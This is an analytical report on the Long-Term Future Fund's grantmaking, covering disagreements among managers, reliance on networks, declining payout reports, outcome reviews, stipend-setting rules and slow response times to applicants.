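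Parikh said he had disagreed with colleagues about which research would be productive and about how a fund should decide which kinds to support. Eth noticed more disagreement about outreach, forecasting and some governance work than about technical research, where the path to impact is more direct. Habryka said the managers had recently been too busy to discuss grants much, and a single manager's inside view gets little challenge when only the chair checks it, so many disagreements probably never came up.

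Wei Dai, who has long written about philosophical problems in AI safety, raised an extreme case in the same thread. He asked whether the fund had seen promising proposals in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Zhang could not recall any, and said he was confused about how anyone could tell whether someone was making substantive progress in it.

Dai answered that one judges it like any other philosophical topic, by reasoning about it oneself or deferring to others. He considered the lack of a less subjective method a major reason to work on metaphilosophy. Solving metaphilosophy might supply such a method, if philosophical questions have right answers. His answer leaves grantmakers with the same choice between their own reasoning and deference, since a better method would come only after someone had funded the research.

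### Networks or expertise

In a comment under Bergal's reflections, Rebecca Kagan criticized this dependence on other people's opinions, which made applicants already known to the fund much more likely to get money. She had left the fund because of her duties on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds, and she stayed away because she had become skeptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles, with little supervision.

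Some of the pattern existed before the managers made any decisions. Parikh looked at how roughly 200 top applicants had heard of the fund, and estimated that 50 to 60 percent had heard through the effective altruism community. But references also favor people with connections when two proposals are equally good, and they matter most for research that is hard to evaluate. A manager's own assessment of a proposal can help an applicant the managers don't know. Hubinger supported a $2,491 grant to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom none of the managers knew well, because he found the proposal to study the evolution of human altruism very exciting. However, the grant was small, and Hubinger already had some experience with Carauleanu's collaborator.

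The fund held that judging such research takes expertise. It recruited Gleave and Bergal for their backgrounds in AI safety, according to its *September 2020* (2020) payout report. In 2023, Zhang thought the next chair should be quite good at alignment research, though not necessarily among the best. Otherwise, he thought, mediocre scientists or non-technical people would implicitly set the research agenda. He based this on his impression of how good funders of new sciences had worked, but said he had not studied that history.

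Bergal had seen evaluators she considered weaker sometimes want to reject grants she thought were really good, and sometimes miss a problem that made a grant bad. Joel Becker doubted that this mattered much near the funding bar, where grants should be about equally valuable. Parikh replied that quite a few grants that seemed marginal to some managers seemed harmful to others, particularly the more experienced ones. Becker suggested letting junior evaluators approve grants with little potential for harm and sending only the riskier ones to a senior colleague. Bergal was confident that less expert managers would make worse grants by her standards, but did not know how much worse, or whether faster decisions would make up for it.

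Expertise helps most when the expert has time to read the work. The managers had only a few hours a week, which left little time to read an agenda as dense as Kosoy's. An expert without that time has to ask other people about the work, much as a generalist would. The expert probably knows better whom to ask, but finds those people through the personal networks that Kagan was worried about.

### Why detailed reports became rarer

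The early payout reports explained many grants at length, though from a favorable angle. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the summary. Habryka published only short explanations for the next round because the managers had run out of time. Long write-ups returned in 2020, but some people told the fund that the write-ups might discourage applicants who did not want their grant described in detail. Public reports became optional for grantees in 2021, and by December the write-ups were shorter because there were more grants and the managers had little time.

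Bergal then stopped requiring detailed reports and replaced them with a public database of grants. She thought the fund could do good by adding to the community's shared reasoning or by making more good grants. She had always believed more in the second, especially for the LTFF, and thought that optional reporting had brought in better opportunities. She had hoped that managers would still choose to publish reports, but concluded in hindsight that they were never going to without active encouragement.

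Donors can judge research with clear results without reading the manager's reasoning, but when research is illegible, that reasoning may be all they can examine. Shorter reports were therefore worst for donors when the research was illegible, because they had the least other evidence about it.

### What became of the grantees

The fund did little systematic checking of its own. Grantees had to submit progress reports, but managers reviewed past work in detail only when someone applied for a renewal. In the fund's December 2020 question thread, Habryka said that the managers had not forecast how grants would turn out. They therefore had no record of their expectations to compare with the results. Setting up useful forecasts for his own work at LessWrong took Habryka 5 to 10 hours, and he thought this would be too slow for many small grants.

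Bergal had chaired the fund, and her 2023 list of "great" grants includes only those she considered successes. Most of the recipients had produced something outsiders could see, such as a podcast or Robert Miles's videos about AI safety. Kosoy's work is the clearest example on the list of research that outsiders would struggle to evaluate, and Bergal did not explain how she judged that grant a success.

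*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the most systematic outside review. It covers grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and generally did not contact the grantees. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

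| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, met or beat expectations. If all six unknown cases had also succeeded, the share would be 74 percent. Sempere described the success rate as 30 to 40 percent, which he found intuitively disappointing but possibly right for a fund that takes risks. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to fare significantly better, which gives some support to judging people by their record.

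The unknown cases matter most for illegible research, and they accounted for 36 percent of the money. Sempere at first suspected that these projects had failed, but after following up on some of the grants, he concluded that some grantees had apparently produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard to interpret. A quick search is therefore likely to undercount such successes. The sample also includes community and outreach projects, so its success rate is not specific to independent researchers.

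Sempere was not fully independent of the fund either. It had given him $41,337 in 2020 for his own research, and the idea for the review came from Ozzie Gooen, who was a guest manager in 2021. He kept most of the individual assessments private to avoid hurting grantees, so others cannot check his ratings.

The later payout reports mention outcomes only occasionally. Gabriel Mukobi, whom the fund supported through a master's degree at Stanford, published several papers and got into four of the six PhD programs he applied to. Some managers had doubted his proposed research directions but considered those doubts less important because the grant was meant to build skills.

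The fund made many upskilling grants, which pay people to learn the field before producing research, and in 2023 it promised to evaluate them. Such an evaluation could have shown how well the managers identified promising people who had not yet produced research. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 list of the fund's recent publications does not include one, and none appears to have come out since.

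## What grantees were paid and how long they waited

The fund usually aimed to pay grantees about 70 percent of what they could have earned for similar work in industry. Managers used this heuristic especially for new grantees who had not yet proved themselves. Parikh described it in "How we set grant and stipend amounts", an appendix to the April 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues.

After deciding to fund someone, a manager estimated what similar work would pay in industry where the applicant planned to live, then compared 70 percent of that salary with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount based on other factors, such as the applicant's track record. The chair and Parikh reviewed the result.

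A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants asked whether applicants requested enough money and how bad it was to request too much. Under Parikh's procedure, fund managers might trim a request that was somewhat too high but would probably not raise a low one, so people who asked for little tended to get little.

Habryka used the same rule and favored a middle level of pay. He thought many of the best people would go into industry if stipends were too low, while stipends that were too high would attract people who wanted a grant because nobody would supervise them closely or expect much visible progress. He also wanted a fairly objective standard, so that applicants could work out a reasonable request without long negotiations.

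Parikh added that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. The fund expected them to work full-time but gave them no health insurance, office or operations staff, and a grant offered less security than a job. He thought the fund's stipends were probably lower than salaries at established AI safety organizations.

Habryka also thought self-employed people should receive 20 to 40 percent more than employees, to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. A researcher who could earn $200,000 at a company would receive $140,000 under the 70 percent rule, or $168,000 to $196,000 with Habryka's addition. On paper, the addition cancels about half to nearly all of the discount, but the researcher has to pay the extra costs out of it. Parikh's appendix mentions the missing benefits but no fixed addition for them, so the same researcher might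 have received quite different offers from different managers.

### What the stipends looked like

The largest stipend that Habryka explained was Alexander Turner's $220,000 for a year of full-time work. Habryka did not publish the calculation. Under the 70 percent rule alone, the stipend would imply an industry salary of about $314,000, or between $224,000 and $262,000 if it included the addition for self-employment.

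The table lists Turner's stipend alongside others from the same report and from the 2024 report by Zhang and colleagues. The yearly rates are calculated from the length of each grant.

| Grantee | What the money covered | Amount | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner | 12 months of research on shard theory and interpretability | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| John Wentworth | 12 months of research on natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds might share | $200,000 | $200,000 |
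| Thomas Kwa | 6 months of interpretability and control research | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | 12 months of research on using language models in alignment work | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | 6 months of interpretability research | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Logan Smith | 6 months of work on sparse autoencoders | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Robert Miles | 12 months of videos and outreach, not counting $50,000 for contractors and other expenses | $71,000 | $71,000 |
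| Tamsin Leake | 6 months of theoretical alignment research | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Iván Godoy | 6 months of full-time study and research, and starting a group in Buenos Aires | $6,000 | $12,000 |

Turner's yearly rate was about 18 times Godoy's. Local wages and experience probably explain much of the gap, but the amounts applicants requested also mattered. Miles asked for $71,000, which Zhang and colleagues considered substantially less than he could have earned elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy's combined stipend from the fund and MIRI was about $100,000 a year, less than half of Turner's rate.

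### How much was fair

In the September 2023 thread by Linch and colleagues, Zhang wrote that managers disagreed about good applicants who asked for unusually high stipends. Some considered "naive" expected value, or how much good the money would do. Others gave weight to fairness among grantees, equal sacrifice by the fund and the grantee, the risk of worsening power dynamics, or the norms of the grantee's field. He gave the example of a graduate student in a technical subject, whose university would pay far less than a company would.

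If the university pays a student $40,000 and a company would pay $200,000, the 70 percent rule gives a stipend of $140,000. Whether this maximizes expected value depends on what the student would do without the higher stipend. If they would finish the degree on $40,000, the other $100,000 could pay for a second researcher. If they would leave for the company, the higher stipend may be worth paying.

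The higher figure is fairer to the student, because academic pay would be less than what other grantees receive for work that might be less valuable. It also makes the grantees' sacrifices more equal, since a student on academic pay gives up 80 percent of the industry salary and other grantees give up 30 percent. The student also gets a degree, which could justify lower pay, but Zhang answered that most of the fund's academic grantees did not want to become professors and cared less than usual about academic prestige. They had often chosen graduate school because few other places offered good technical mentorship.

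Local norms are a reason to pay $40,000. Zhang worried that paying much more would look strange and would in a sense be "defecting" on academia. He did not explain how power dynamics applied to the case, and they could support either amount. A student who gets $140,000 from one funder may hesitate to disagree with that funder, although one who gets $40,000 depends more on the university.

Several of the fund's grants to PhD students were close to academic pay. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a year at the University of Waterloo, but about two-thirds of it was for tuition, which left roughly $17,000 for living expenses. Ondrej Bajgar received $11,579 towards two years at Oxford. However, the fund seldom raised low requests, so these amounts may reflect what students asked for more than what managers thought they deserved.

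A reader of the April 2023 report asked why the fund compared its grantees with industry when most of the individuals it paid seemed to be doing academic research. Someone replied that professors receive much of their reward as prestige, tenure and power over graduate students, and that the LTFF could offer none of these, so it had to pay in money, as a company does. The same person looked up a computer science professor at Berkeley and found a salary above $300,000, not counting any consulting income. Another participant found an assistant professor there earning $150,000.

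These salaries are not a good guide to what most grantees would have earned in academia. One person who replied placed most of the fund's grantees between graduate student and early professor, and agreed that famous professors were a poor comparison. Graduate students and postdocs earn much less than professors, so the objection is strongest for junior researchers, and Parikh said the 70 percent rule was especially common for them. Parikh's better defense is his claim that lower offers would push some of them into industry. But neither he nor Habryka gave figures for how many applicants had turned down a stipend or left for a better-paid job.

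After FTX collapsed, many good projects could no longer pay what they had paid before. Habryka himself found it plausible that the field should cut stipends substantially and accept losing some talent, so that it could better survive the next shock. He was very unsure, because growing public concern about AI might bring in more money. It might also bring in more researchers, whose competition would lower wages, and he thought that would be good too.

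Pay did not clearly fall in the later grants. David Udell received $100,000 for a year in October 2022 and $80,000, including computing costs, in December 2023. Garrett Baker's yearly rate fell from $96,000 to $70,000. But Sviatoslav Chalnev's stipend for six months of interpretability research rose from $35,000 in July 2023 to $40,000 in April 2024, and Wentworth's $200,000 grant came in January 2024.

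### How long applicants waited

The fund's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Bergal also gave a mean of 54 days, but it is hard to compare with the median because it covered the fund's whole history and she warned that it was very unstable. In September, Zhang estimated a median of about a month and a mean of about two months. On those figures, the slower half of applicants would have waited at least three months on average.

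Esben Kran asked in two threads for separate figures for accepted applications, and the managers did not answer in either. Desk rejections are presumably quicker than full evaluations, so people who received grants may have waited longer than the overall median.

The fund's website promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. The median wait was close to four weeks, so the fund broke its promise mainly on the slower half of applications. Ryan Carey, commenting in the September thread, called the malfunction "severe". He pointed out that the two-month average included many easy decisions, and he understood that applicants whose deadline had passed might have to send several emails and wait weeks more for an update. He wanted the website to give realistic waiting times, and the fund to give applicants a new date when it missed the old one. He argued that if the fund could not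 manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

Zhang called this "very fair" and apologized for the eight-week promise, which he thought the fund had already removed. He suggested that donors who cared about speed consider Manifund, and said the LTFF's slowness was a key reason for Manifund's regranting program.

Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the SFF and Longview, and doubted that the LTFF was slower than other funders of its age. It had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months, mostly with part-time staff. Manifund's experience as an SFF applicant gives his view some support. One of its staff reported waiting about five months for a decision, compared with two or three in earlier years.

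Abraham Rowe, who had long raised money for nonprofits, guessed that a funder replying in two months was faster than 80 percent of foundations, and one replying in one month faster than 95 percent. He put the usual wait at three to six months but was unsure that traditional funders were the right comparison. Someone choosing between a research stipend and a job offer usually cannot plan around a wait that long, though an established charity often can.

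Habryka thought Carey's judgment was unfair because the fund's volume had grown about fivefold in one to two years. Carey agreed that a temporary surge of that size could cause real trouble. Another reader replied that the fund had had enough time to adapt, since the surge had lasted between eight months and two years. Monthly applications grew about 2.6-fold between late 2021 and early 2023, so the workload increased a lot, but probably less than Habryka suggested.

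The fund could have corrected its inaccurate promise without making decisions faster, so none of these defenses excuses it. Parikh and Zhang agreed that they should set more accurate expectations, but doubted that doing so earlier would have raised the fund's impact by more than 10 percent.

### Why decisions were slow

Bergal put much of the blame on the fund's structure and a fair share on herself. The fund asked managers to work at least five hours a week, but they worked less. They had other jobs and nobody formally managed them, so she could not count on them to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. Rolling applications made this harder because each applicant had a separate deadline and the work never stopped, whereas with fixed rounds managers could set aside a busy period three times a year.

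Habryka estimated that the whole fund ran on about 1.5 full-time equivalents. If a full-time year is about 1,800 hours, the fund had roughly three hours, including administration, for each of its 878 applications a year.

Bergal, the chair, became the bottleneck because she assigned applications, tracked deadlines and checked evaluations made by only one manager. Turnover was high, and new managers needed more of her time per application than experienced ones. She described the job as "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members rarely interacted. Zhang attributed some of the fund's problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether an hour spent on the fund did more good than an hour at Open Philanthropy.

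The fund already had automatic deadline reminders, but Zhang explained that once a manager has ignored one deadline, that manager and the rest of the group find it much easier to ignore the next. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make particular people responsible for their colleagues' deadlines. This was one of the fund's four highest priorities, but not the highest. The shortage of money slowed replies further, because managers had put some grants on hold and were spending time on fundraising. Eth added that managers deliberated longer over borderline cases when the bar was higher.

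Bergal considered hiring more managers, finding a full-time chair, letting several senior managers check evaluations, and replacing the fund with independent regrantors. Regrantors could choose the grants that excited them, but she expected this system to miss good applications that came in through the open form. In September she said the fund should return to fixed rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, ideally including a chair, within a few months. The fund kept rolling applications. Zhang began working on EA Funds almost full-time, and Parikh became chair.

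Zhang and colleagues gave no response time in their report for May 2023 to March 2024, so the payout reports do not show whether the extra capacity helped. In EA Funds' closing announcement, Parikh conceded that grantmaking within CEA benefits greatly from dedicated staff, particularly when there are many small grants. Some applicants were still waiting for a decision when the fund closed, and he promised them an answer.

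### What the waiting cost

Some applicants described waits much longer than the median. One applied at the end of April 2023, emailed twice over the next four months without a reply, and got an apology only after a public complaint. Another waited four months, also got no reply to emails, and found the treatment disrespectful. The head of AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, reported that it ran out of money while waiting for the LTFF. By then, the head no longer wanted to run the project even with full funding. The head later learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money. People with bad experiences are more likely to post about them, so these accounts don't show how common such waits were. They do confirm that poor communication made the delays worse.

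An applicant writing in *Uncommon career advice* argued that certainty matters more than speed, and that it is worse to expect an answer in 30 days and get it in 35 than to expect it in 90 and get it in 85. The applicant also thought that published averages make things worse, because someone who has waited slightly longer than the average cannot tell whether the decision is late. This is a good objection to Carey's request for typical response times, but not to his request for a new date whenever the fund missed one. A cautious deadline that the fund nearly always met would have helped applicants more than a median response time.

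Zhang admitted that the LTFF rarely gave feedback to applicants it rejected and gave only limited feedback to those it accepted. SoGive, a smaller grantmaker, had given feedback to every applicant, using junior staff to help with calls and notes. Parikh doubted that this method would scale, since he recalled that SoGive had 26 applicants and the LTFF about 1,000.

Slow decisions were especially awkward for people on short grants, and many stipends lasted only three to six months. To allow for a three-month wait, someone with a six-month grant had to apply for a renewal halfway through, with only three months of work to show. The fund said it was happy to renew grants for people who made strong progress, and it supported Logan Smith for two years with $40,000 every six months. But renewal was not guaranteed, and the reader who had asked about stipend requests also wondered how independent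 researchers avoided gaps between grants.

The fund gave one anonymous grantee $12,000 for two months of living expenses before a job at a think tank began. It also gave Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for research they had already done on what can go wrong when an AI system optimizes an imperfect measure of what people want. Retroactive grants let researchers start without waiting for funding, but they suit only people who can afford to work without knowing whether they will be paid.

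Grantees whose plans changed could return unspent money. Zhang said this sometimes happened but had no figures. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, finished his master's degree in March instead of June and did not need all of his $40,680.
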